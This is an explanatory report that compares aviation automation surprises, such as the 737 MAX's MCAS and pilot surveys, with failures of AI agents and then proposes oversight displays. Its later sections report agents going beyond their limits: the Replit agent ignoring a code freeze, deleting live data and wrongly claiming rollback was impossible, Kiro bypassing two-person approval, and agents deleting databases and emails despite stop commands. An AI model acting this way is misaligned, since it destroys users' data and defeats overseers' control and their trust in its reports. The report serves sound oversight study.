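Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Before the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing made several changes to MCAS:

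- It compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can no longer move the stabilizer so far that a pilot can't control the aircraft with the column alone.
- The "AOA DISAGREE" message works on every aircraft.

The FAA also revised the checklists and required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, including on MCAS and on failures that set off several alerts at once. Before the accidents, pilots who flew the previous 737 could qualify to fly the MAX with a computer course.

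In 2019, the NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure, they account for every alert the failure might cause. Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers' safety assessments of significant changes to airliners to use realistic pilot response times and consider how a failure affects the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.

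The Act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed it, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, but the revision dealt mainly with hidden failures. What counts as a "realistic" response time is still open to argument, since the captain of Lion Air 610 took from about one second to 11 seconds to respond to the same fault. Boeing's redesign depends less on response time, because a pilot who responds slowly can now still control the aircraft with the column.

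## 2013–2026: How often surprises occur and which remedies have been tested

Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX after two crashes dealt with one system. How much effort the wider problem of automation surprises deserves depends partly on how often they occur and how often they lead to harm. A large review for the FAA and a survey of Dutch airline pilots come closest to answering these questions.

### The FAA's second review

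The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated the FAA's 1996 review. The group brought together regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' representatives and researchers. Kathy Abbott led it with two others, and Sarter and Woods were again among the members, so it was not a fresh pair of eyes. But it had far more data than the first review:

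- 26 accidents since the 1996 review
- 20 "major incidents", which accident agencies had investigated although they fell short of accidents
- 734 reports sent to an American incident reporting system, mostly by pilots
- 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had sat in the cockpit and recorded errors

The group sorted the accidents, incidents and reports by the problems that the investigators or pilots had described. These are the approximate shares for the categories closest to automation surprise:

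| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Pilot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and not ready to take control | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |

The figure of 5 percent for poor understanding comes from pilots' own reports and may be too low. Pilots who reported only that the aircraft behaved oddly may have been unaware of gaps in their knowledge, as some pilots in the 1993 simulator study were.

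About 60 percent of the pilot reports included an error in using the FMS. Most were programming errors, such as loading the wrong runway or losing a waypoint while changing the route. In almost all of these cases, the crew had not checked the entry against the clearance. The crew at Cali made the same kind of error.

The figures for mode selection errors are harder to use. The main text cites these errors in 27 percent of the accidents, which would be seven, but an appendix says that only two were identified. The appendix lists two kinds of error, so its figure may count kinds rather than accidents, but the working group doesn't explain the difference. It does warn that investigators may lack the data to recognize a mode selection error. They could easily miss one on an aircraft like the one at Bangalore, whose recorder did not store the panel settings.

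On the observed flights, 63 percent of the errors crews made with automation had no consequences. The other 37 percent were followed by another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. Crews caught about half of all the errors before anything else went wrong. Nearly half of all the errors occurred during the descent, approach and landing.

### What Dutch pilots reported

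In the second study, *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) used questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, who were asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of these pilots, 180 described an event. In the earlier paper on the same survey, *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

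In 90 percent of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state. One event damaged an aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimated that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

The question covered very mild surprises. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, after which the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why it did this but was still surprised for "a fraction of a second". This counts as one event, the same as a crew never working out why its aircraft has slowed by 90 knots.

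### Why neither study gives an accident rate

The FAA study has no figures for the total number of flights or surprises, so it cannot be used to calculate how often surprises cause accidents per flight, or how often a surprise leads to an accident. The researchers chose the 26 accidents because they were relevant to automation, so the 46 percent is a share of a selected group. They also selected incident reports by keyword, and they warned that none of their percentages were rates of occurrence.

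A problem's presence in an accident also doesn't show that it caused the accident. Observers recorded a weather threat on almost 60 percent of ordinary flights, so investigators would learn very little from finding bad weather in 60 percent of accidents. Errors in cross-checking are more informative because they appeared in almost 60 percent of the accidents and less than half as often on observed flights. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group gives no figure for unexpected automation behaviour on ordinary flights to compare with the 46 percent.

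The Dutch survey, by contrast, estimates how many surprises pilots have, but it can't be used to estimate how many end in a crash because it excludes pilots who died in one. The pilots who volunteered may also have had more surprises than their colleagues, or remembered them better.

A rough calculation suggests that very few automation surprises are fatal. The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year, so three surprises a year is one in 112 flights. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If pilots everywhere were surprised as often as the Dutch volunteers, there would have been at least 360,000 surprises that year. Even if a surprise had caused all seven accidents, only about one surprise in 50,000 would have been fatal.

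This estimate rests on one national survey and a single year of accidents, so it could be far off, but even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion that nearly all surprises end harmlessly. The FAA group described commercial aviation as the safest transport system in the world, with an accident rate that had never been lower, and gave automation some of the credit. The group also found that the system depends on pilots to deal with problems as they arise. Its data couldn't show how many accidents pilots prevent, because hardly anyone collects reports of things that went right.

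### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare two explanations of surprise. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had set out the first, which they called complacency, in 2010. In their account, people come to trust a reliable system and so check it less, and each uneventful flight strengthens the habit. A pilot who has seen an aircraft level off correctly hundreds of times may stop checking whether the altitude mode is armed.

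Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field proposed the second explanation in 2016. In their sensemaking account, a pilot is always fitting what the instruments show into a current understanding of the situation, which they call a frame. For a while, the pilot can explain away a reading that doesn't quite fit. A pilot who sees the aircraft still descending, for example, may assume it hasn't yet reached the altitude where it should level off. The surprise comes when the mismatch grows too large, and the pilot then has to look for another explanation.

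The two accounts lead to different remedies. If complacency is the main problem, airlines should get pilots to check more. If sensemaking is, a pilot may be checking diligently and misreading what the checks show, so better explanations and practice with ambiguous situations would help more. De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions from them:

| Question | Complacency | Sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
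|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust in the automation? | Probably, and considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a large reduction |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alert or the other pilot | Often the pilot | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | Mostly "system malfunction" |

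They concluded that the sensemaking model fitted better on all three points. The first two results do favor that model, but less strongly than this conclusion implies. The statistical tests show only that the answers weren't spread evenly across the options, and neither model predicted an even spread. A pilot can also notice a problem personally but only after ten minutes without checking, which is what complacency would look like.

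The third result is the weakest. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 percent of the events. De Boer and Dekker reinterpreted this as a lack of understanding, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable that a wrong mental model is a more likely explanation than a broken part. That may often be true, but malfunctions are too common to rule out without looking at each event. Observers in the FAA study recorded an aircraft malfunction of some kind on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, though few of these would have involved the autoflight system. On Turkish 1951, the altimeter was faulty, and the crew also didn't know how the fault affected the thrust.

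The paper also calculates its percentages on different bases. Pilots could name several causes and gave 315 answers for the 180 events. They blamed excessive trust or complacency 38 times, which the paper reports as 12 percent. That is a share of the answers, while the 63 percent for malfunctions is a share of the events. As a share of events, the figure for excessive trust or complacency is 21 percent. The paper reports lack of knowledge at 19 percent without making the base clear. If that is also a share of events, more pilots blamed complacency than lack of knowledge.

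A separate question avoids this difficulty. Pilots rated how often various factors play a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and excessive trust 2.9. This only slightly favours the sensemaking model, and people may be less willing to admit to complacency than to a gap in their training.

The flights observed for the FAA study support both accounts. Crews often skipped cross-checks, and this rarely caused trouble, so they learned that checking had little benefit. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. Observers, however, emphasized that good crews worked out in advance what a mode would do. The two accounts may mostly describe different stages of the same event, with complacency affecting when pilots look and sensemaking affecting what they conclude.

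### Displays that describe behaviour and cues that pilots can feel

Several experiments have tested whether better feedback helps. In 1998 Michael Feary and colleagues reported one in which airline pilots flew a complete flight in a simulator. The researchers had designed a display that described what the aircraft was doing vertically instead of naming the control modes, and a training program on the logic of vertical guidance. One group of pilots had neither, a second had only the training, and a third had both.

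The trained pilots performed better than untrained pilots, and those who also had the new display performed best. This is good evidence because the researchers measured what pilots did during the flight, not whether they liked the display. It also shows that teaching mode logic can help, which the developers of the autopilot tutor mentioned earlier had not yet shown. But no group had the new display without the training, so we can't tell how well it would work for a pilot who had never studied the logic behind it.

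Other experiments tested ways to draw pilots' attention to mode changes. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter (1999) had pilots fly a simulator in which an automated system sometimes changed mode without a command. Some pilots got the usual visual signal, some felt a vibration, and some got both. Pilots who felt the vibration detected more of the changes and responded faster, and the vibration didn't interfere with their other visual tasks. Mark Nikolic and Sarter obtained a similar result in 2001 with visual signals in pilots' peripheral vision.

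These experiments measured detection, and better detection alone would not have helped the nine pilots in the 747 eye-tracking study who looked at the code for the wrong mode and did nothing. A cue would also have to be selective, because the modes changed about 43 times per flight in the 737 callout study, and pilots would soon learn to ignore a vibration at every change. Sklar and Sarter could reserve the vibration for unexpected changes because they had planned those changes themselves. A real aircraft would need a way to identify which changes the pilot isn't expecting.

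### Software that looks for likely surprises

In 2015, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 16 pilots in a motion simulator during a conflict with the autopilot. The pilots noticed that something was wrong but didn't understand it, and they searched the displays widely and inefficiently. The researchers then analysed the autopilot's logic to find mode changes that it made silently. They built a demonstrator that detected such a change as it happened and displayed a message explaining the autopilot's behaviour.

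Seven people tried the demonstrator in three conflicts, and the researchers reported that it was effective. With so few participants, the trial is better evidence that the idea is workable than of how much it would help. Its advantage over a vibration is that it can give the pilot the reason for a change. On Turkish 1951, a message that thrust had gone to idle because of a low radio height reading might have let the crew connect the fault they knew about with the thrust they weren't watching. This is speculation, and the message would have competed for their attention with a checklist and several other tasks.

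Such software can detect only the conflicts its designers have defined. At Cali, the FMS followed a valid command to fly to a real beacon, and nothing in the mode logic was unusual. To detect that the beacon was the wrong one, the software would have needed some evidence of where the crew meant to go.

### Fewer modes

A more radical remedy is to remove some of the modes, since a pilot can't confuse two modes if there is only one. The FAA group recommended that designers of future aircraft reduce the number and complexity of modes "from the pilot's perspective" and improve the feedback on mode changes. Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing published principles for a simpler autoflight interface in 2004. But to find out whether pilots predict the aircraft's behaviour better with a simpler interface, researchers have to compare it with the old one using the same tasks.

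On the observed flights, pilots regularly switched to basic modes such as vertical speed because they couldn't meet a controller's request with the more advanced functions. If a designer had removed those modes to simplify the interface, the pilots would have had to fly by hand or refuse the clearance. One airline also told the group about a common type of altitude restriction that its FMS couldn't handle correctly, although pilots could enter it and the screen might look right. Designers who simplify the interface therefore also need to make sure that the remaining functions can do what controllers ask.

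A new interface would take decades to reach most pilots. The FAA group thought that comprehensive changes to standardize existing cockpits might not be realistic and that complete standardization could hold back improvements.

### Training pilots to anticipate

After the 1996 review, some airlines made pilots call out mode changes. The working group considered this only partly successful. Crews who made the calls and did the checks correctly still became confused about modes, which fits the results of the 737 callout study. The crews who avoided confusion tended to know more about the system than their procedures required, and to brief each other on what it would do next.

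The comparison is observational and draws on more than 2,200 written descriptions of flights on which observers had rated the crew's use of automation as either poor or outstanding. Observers would probably rate a crew highly for anticipating a mode change, so it is unsurprising that the highly rated crews anticipated changes. The observers also came from the airlines they were observing and may have had different standards. The finding suggests that training should aim to teach crews to anticipate mode changes, but it doesn't show that training can do so.

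Experiments on surprise give some more direct evidence, though they test how pilots handle an aircraft rather than how well they predict its modes. In *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017), 20 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in predictable scenarios. They then had to recover from one stall they expected and one they did not. When surprised, they had significantly more difficulty following the recovery steps they had just practised. A pilot who passes a predictable simulator check may therefore do much worse when the same event comes without warning.

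In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a way to prepare pilots for surprises. Ten pilots practised dealing with control problems in an unpredictable order and in varied situations, while another ten practised the same failures in a predictable way. The first group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but showed better understanding and performed better in a surprise test afterwards. The two groups did equally well on tests without a surprise, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the difference. The study was small, and it tested the pilots soon after training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

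There is less evidence of this kind for monitoring. A Boeing survey by Barbara Holder, which the FAA group cites, found that 99 percent of pilots considered monitoring and cross-checking important, but only 47 percent said their recurrent training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors. Sixty-one percent reported having difficulty with the FMS several times during their first six months on an aircraft, and only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared for it. Pilots wanted more training on surprises, mode changes and realistic use of the equipment.

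These opinions are good evidence that pilots find their training incomplete, but they can't show that an hour of training in monitoring would make a pilot notice a wrong mode. To find out, researchers would have to train one group and not another, then test both with unexpected mode changes, as Feary and colleagues did for vertical guidance.

### Guidance up to 2026

Official advice has shifted its focus from automation modes to the aircraft's path. Several airlines told the FAA group that they had overemphasized mode awareness, which led pilots to concentrate on reading codes aloud and neglect what the codes meant for the flight. The group recommended that airlines base their policies on "flight path management", which means controlling the aircraft's direction, speed and height, with automation as one tool. It also recommended that the policies specify when pilots may fly by hand and encourage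 them to tell controllers when they can't comply with a clearance.

*Recommendation 16-10*, from ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, took up the call for a flight path management policy, and the committee's steering group adopted it unanimously. In November 2022, nine years after the 2013 report, the FAA issued an advisory circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, which covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automated systems. The circular recommends practices to airlines but doesn't bind them.

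In its guidance on crew training, EASA tells European airlines to cover automation, monitoring and intervention, and surprise and startle. They may also use "evidence-based training", which assesses pilots separately on managing the flight path through automation and managing it by hand. This makes it harder for good manual flying to hide a weakness in managing the automation.

Both agencies rely mainly on training and procedures, which can reach pilots of existing aircraft fairly quickly. But the most convincing experiments on mode changes involved new displays and cues, which airlines can't add just by changing a manual.

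An Australian flight illustrates the newer advice to pilots. On 30 August 2023, an Alliance Airlines Fokker 100 was descending towards Adelaide with the autoflight system on. According to the ATSB (2024), Australia's transport safety agency, it went below the minimum safe altitude of 3,800 feet for that part of the arrival. The captain noticed and commanded the aircraft to hold its altitude. The first officer saw that it was still descending, disconnected the autopilot and began a climb. The aircraft had gone about 480 feet too low. The crew later reconnected the autopilot, which followed the radio beams to the runway, and landed normally.

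The ATSB found that the FMS had not captured the selected altitude, but couldn't determine why. The event was an automation surprise by any definition, whether a part failed, a pilot made an incorrect entry or the system followed a rule the crew didn't know. The crew recovered without knowing the cause. They compared the aircraft's height with where it should have been, and when the automation didn't respond to a command, the first officer stopped relying on it. The ATSB advised crews to monitor the autoflight system continuously and react quickly, which is sound advice but doesn't help them predict when an altitude capture will fail.

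## 2025–2026: Mistaken beliefs about what AI agents are doing

The crew near Adelaide could check the automation against an altimeter, but a person supervising an AI agent may have no equivalent instrument. Agents also have no standard counterpart to the flight mode annunciator (FMA), so users have to work out what an agent is doing from its settings, messages and results.

### What corresponds to a flight mode

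An AI agent's behavior depends on what it has permission to change, whether it is planning or acting, which instructions are still in the model's context, which tools it can use, and what work it has passed to other agents. It has no single setting equivalent to an aircraft's flight mode.

Replit sells an agent that builds web applications from a user's descriptions. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, announced four levels of autonomy for users to choose from. They range from Low, where the agent only works through a list of tasks, to Max, where it does all the planning itself. Replit also offers automatic routing, which picks a model for each task unless the user chooses one. With routing on, the model can change without a new command, as a flight mode can in an indirect mode change.

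Permissions can change less visibly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses public reports of failures involving AI systems. In one case, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's high-level access when it took on a bug fix. This let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of a system, which took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In another case, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS and used an access token meant for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and the agent erased the company's database and backups in about nine seconds.

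An agent that plans without acting is like a flight director with the autopilot off. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs near him. He expected a list of options, but the agent used his card to buy a dozen eggs for about $31.

A user's instructions to an AI agent are a little like the targets stored in an autoflight system, but they are easier to lose. At each step, the language model works from a text called its context, which includes the instructions and a record of the work so far. The context has a maximum length, so in a long session the software may summarize or drop older parts. The 737 crew's system kept a cruise altitude that they had forgotten and no longer wanted, whereas an agent can lose an instruction that the user is still relying on.

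| Part of the agent's state | Closest counterpart in flight | How it can change without a fresh command | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the active mode can control | The agent inherits or finds someone's access | Kiro and PocketOS incidents |
| Planning or acting | Flight director alone, or autopilot engaged | The agent goes from finding an option to carrying it out | Egg purchase |
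| Instructions in context | Stored targets | Software shortens the context | Developers' accounts of agents forgetting decisions |
| Tools and model | Sensors and computers that a mode uses | Routing picks another model, or another team changes the setup | Replit's product description; one developer's account |
| Work passed to other agents | Links between autopilot and autothrottle | The main agent starts or redirects another one | Analogy only |

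Wang and colleagues did not survey which of these changes products show on screen, but in some of their cases a display was missing when the user needed it. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. This was one incident with one product, and such products change often.

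### When a failure counts as an automation surprise

A reasonable test for an automation surprise is whether the person held a false belief about the agent's state, authority or next action. Taken literally, this test would include almost every incident, because people usually expect an agent to follow their orders and so are wrong about its next action whenever it disobeys.

Another test is whether the user could have predicted the action from the agent's true permissions, settings and instructions. If so, the user's mistaken belief about the agent explains most of the event. But if the agent acted against a clear instruction in its context, a user who knew its true state would have known only that it might disobey, so the disobedience explains more. This difficulty seldom arises with autoflight systems, since even MCAS followed a fixed rule that Boeing could have explained to pilots.

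As with aviation accidents, evidence of what a user believed an AI agent was doing should ideally date from before the failure, but users mostly describe their expectations afterward.

### Replit: a shared database and a freeze that didn't hold

In July 2025, the investor and company founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his business community. He was "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI system and letting it write the code. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had been wrong about several things, or at least disappointed by them.

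Lemkin had thought that the app's development database was separate from the one with live data, but the app had a single database, and the agent had direct access to it. This belief about the agent's authority passes the test easily, because if he had known about the shared database, he could have predicted that a mistake during development might destroy live data. The crew of Turkish 1951 similarly didn't know that their autothrottle depended on the faulty altimeter. SaaStr described the belief only afterwards, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted that the agent had deleted production data while in development, which he said "should never be possible".

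The agent's disobedience explains what happened during the code freeze better than a mistaken belief on Lemkin's part does. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent made changes anyway. The repeated warnings suggest that he had already seen it ignore the freeze, so he had good reason to doubt that it would obey the next warning.

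Still, the word "freeze" may have misled him about the kind of control he had. SaaStr found that nobody could enforce a true code freeze on Replit at the time. As Wang and colleagues put it, a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others. Altitude hold is different because, once engaged, it releases under known conditions. A user who understood that the freeze was only a request might have removed the agent's access to the data, though he still would not have known when the agent would break the freeze.

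After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rollback, which restores an earlier version of the app, wasn't possible. The Stack noted that he seemed to believe it, although Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, while Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts a Fast Company article, credits Replit with the recovery.

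This was a false belief about what the system could do, and it came from the agent. Lemkin could have checked it against the guide. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without evidence that the model had the correct information, a confident guess is at least as good an explanation as deception. SaaStr also says the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A log could confirm the order of events without showing that panic, or anything like it, was the cause.

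The Fast Company article concluded that users of coding agents may overestimate or misunderstand what the agents can do. That fits the shared database and the rollback, but it puts too much blame on the user for the broken freeze, because he had said clearly and repeatedly what he wanted.

Replit now keeps a development database for the editor and a separate one for the published app, as Lemkin had originally believed it did, and its database tool labels the production one. Replit also announced a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since users would still have to leave it to get any work done.

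### OpenClaw: an inbox and a stop command

A 2026 incident involving OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues report that a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She sent it several commands to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

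Wang and colleagues draw on press coverage and an incident database for this summary, which does not give the director's original instructions. It therefore leaves open whether the agent had lost one of them when its context was shortened. Suppose she had told it to ask before deleting anything:

- If the software had dropped that sentence from the context, she held a false belief about the agent's state. The event would resemble an indirect mode change that no display announced.
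- If the sentence was still there, the agent disobeyed it.
- If she had never written such a sentence, she probably misjudged how the agent would interpret her request.

The text the model received just before the first deletion would settle the question. An explanation the agent wrote afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because a model composes such an explanation from whatever text it has at that point.

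Once the deletions had begun, the director knew what the agent was doing but had trouble getting it to do something else, which is a problem of directability. She expected a message from her phone to stop the agent. It didn't, and the summary doesn't give the reason. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current work, in which case she misunderstood how the system handled messages. Or the model may have received them and continued, in which case the agent again failed to follow her instructions. Investigators at Nagoya could establish the rule that kept the autopilot connected, but nobody can infer OpenClaw's rule from an account of its effects.

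### What 695 public reports can show

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents. They searched for names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases, mostly because the system was not an agent, nothing had failed, or the failure did not arise between the agent and a person. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

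Two of the researchers developed categories from a random 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. They ended up with 12 "failure modes", a term that here means kinds of breakdown and has nothing to do with flight modes. They also coded each incident by autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes. At high autonomy, the agent takes the lead, and the person only delegates, approves or observes. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high. An incident could belong to several categories:

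| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear origin of information | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to intervene fails | 25 | 17 |
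| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Delegated authority extends too far | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

All 12 categories occur at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues argue that autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. At low autonomy, for instance, an undetected error tends to remain in a document that somebody could check, whereas an agent with more freedom may carry the error into its next actions. The two levels differ most in the category of having no time to intervene, where 54 of the 60 cases involved high autonomy.

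The 38 cases of limited visibility don't show that automation surprises are rare. The researchers coded only what the reports showed, not what people believed, so a false belief could be present in any of the 12 categories. The largest category combines cases where users did not know what an agent could access with cases where the agent did more than the user had asked. Many of the low-autonomy cases also involve chatbots or voice assistants that produced one bad output, so they are poor comparisons to an autopilot.

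To check their coding, the two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For autonomy, kappa was 0.95. If both coders used the two levels in the same proportions as the whole collection, they would agree by chance about 55 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.95 would mean that they agreed on roughly 98 percent of cases and differed on about three. For the failure modes, kappa ranged from 0.74 for drifting behaviour to 0.93 for unclear roles. These are good results for agreement between the coders, but they don't show that the reports are accurate.

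The main weakness of this evidence is that the reports are not a representative sample. They are mostly in English and about consumer products. Journalists write about severe or strange failures, and companies rarely publicize the mistakes they catch themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the counts as rates. High-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so comparing autonomy levels partly means comparing older systems with newer ones.

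The search also missed 23 relevant incidents in a random sample of 280 records that it had passed over. At that rate, it would have missed about 230 among all 2,775 such records. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete for failures that reach the press.

Neither collection records how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it had taken since the last human input, or whether the user could have undone the result.

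### How 17 developers supervised their agents

Incident reports contain little information about ordinary supervision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers work at Microsoft. So did 12 of the participants, because developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

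The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched while the agent worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small. For production software, an agent typically ran for less than about a minute, though a few developers let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes on prototypes or more ambitious work.

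When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it through an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing "random things" he hadn't asked for. Another described agents that made an important technical decision and forgot it hours later. The instructions may have dropped out of the context, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still there, and the developers had no way to tell which had happened. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

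Some developers also knew little about how their agent was set up. One used the default mode and had hardly changed its configuration. Another worked with an agent that a different team had installed, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. Pilots, by contrast, train on the equipment they fly, even if the training leaves gaps.

Reviewing the output was tiring because there was so much of it and the developers hadn't written it themselves. Each correction could change other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

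- **Treating the plan as a record of the work.** Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed, they took it to be correct. Several admitted that this depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent sometimes wrote.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, explanations or the names of functions for anything odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another became more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

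Developers' reliance on plans most closely resembles what pilots do. A developer who approves a plan and then assumes the agent carried it out is checking an intention instead of the result, like the pilots in the 737 callout study who announced a mode before looking at it. Relying on tests is less similar, because a test runs the code and can catch a mistake if somebody thought to test for it.

Some developers didn't take these shortcuts. One read and approved every line because his colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Others were strict with production software but relaxed with prototypes, which is a sensible way to divide limited attention.

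Dhanorkar and colleagues did not compare the developers' reviews with the code, so the study can't show how many errors the developers missed. They argue that quick scans let subtle mistakes through, which is plausible, but they infer this from what developers said about their habits. Wiener's surveys also relied on self-reports, before researchers tested pilots in a simulator. Researchers could run a comparable test by giving developers an agent that departs from its approved plan and recording who notices. The study's sample was also small, came mostly from one well-funded company, and consisted of keen users who gave their agents short tasks.

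Skipping the monitoring may have been reasonable for those tasks, because a developer could reject the code before it did any harm. Reviewing afterwards can't prevent harm from actions that take effect immediately. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds.

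## Feedback for people overseeing AI agents, and limits of the aviation comparison

The overseer of an AI agent can prevent harm from an action that takes effect immediately only if they can see the action coming and change it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, called these observability and directability, and argued that designers should build in both from the start.

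### What an overseer needs to see and change

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, derived similar requirements from the way people work together. Teammates need to be able to predict and direct one another, and to correct misunderstandings when they notice them. Citing pilots' trouble with the FMS, the researchers wanted automated agents to make their targets, capacities, changes and upcoming actions obvious. For today's AI agents, this suggests three requirements:

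- Show the current task, what the agent is able to change, and its next action with serious consequences.
- Announce any change in these that the overseer didn't order, and give the cause.
- Let the overseer change the task, the limits or the next action without ending the run.

Being able to redirect an agent matters because stopping it can mean losing a function people need. On the 737 MAX, pilots could stop MCAS for good only by giving up electric trim. Klein and colleagues recommended policies, which are limits that people can adjust during the work without rewriting the agent's code or relying on its cooperation. Removing an agent's access to a database is such a policy, but a code freeze typed into a prompt is not, because it relies on the agent to comply.

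Every signal also takes attention. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, noted that automation meant to free people's attention tends to give them more things to track. People can also miss a change that is displayed. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a brigade commander called a staff member to make sure that person had seen an update on a large shared screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests matching the check to the stakes. A log may be enough for low-risk steps, while high-impact ones need a preview or a confirmation. The agent should work on drafts or make reversible changes where possible.

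### An illustration: a status display when permissions change

The following display is a made-up example. A shop manager asks an agent to correct the postal addresses of 4,000 customers. The agent works on a copy of the database, and the manager plans to review the corrections before transferring them to the live one. At 10:20, a colleague adds the agent's account to another project's group, which can edit the live database.

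| Display field | 10:15 | 10:21 |
|---|---|---|
| Active work | Checking addresses, 1,200 of 4,000 | Checking addresses, 1,560 of 4,000 |
| Next consequential action | None | On hold: write 90 corrections to the live database |
| Able to change | Copy of the database | Copy and live database |
| Blocked by software | Live database, customer emails | Customer emails |
| Asked not to do, but not blocked | Change customers' names | Change customers' names |
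| Last change to limits | 9:55, by the manager | 10:20, colleague added the agent to "Data editors" |

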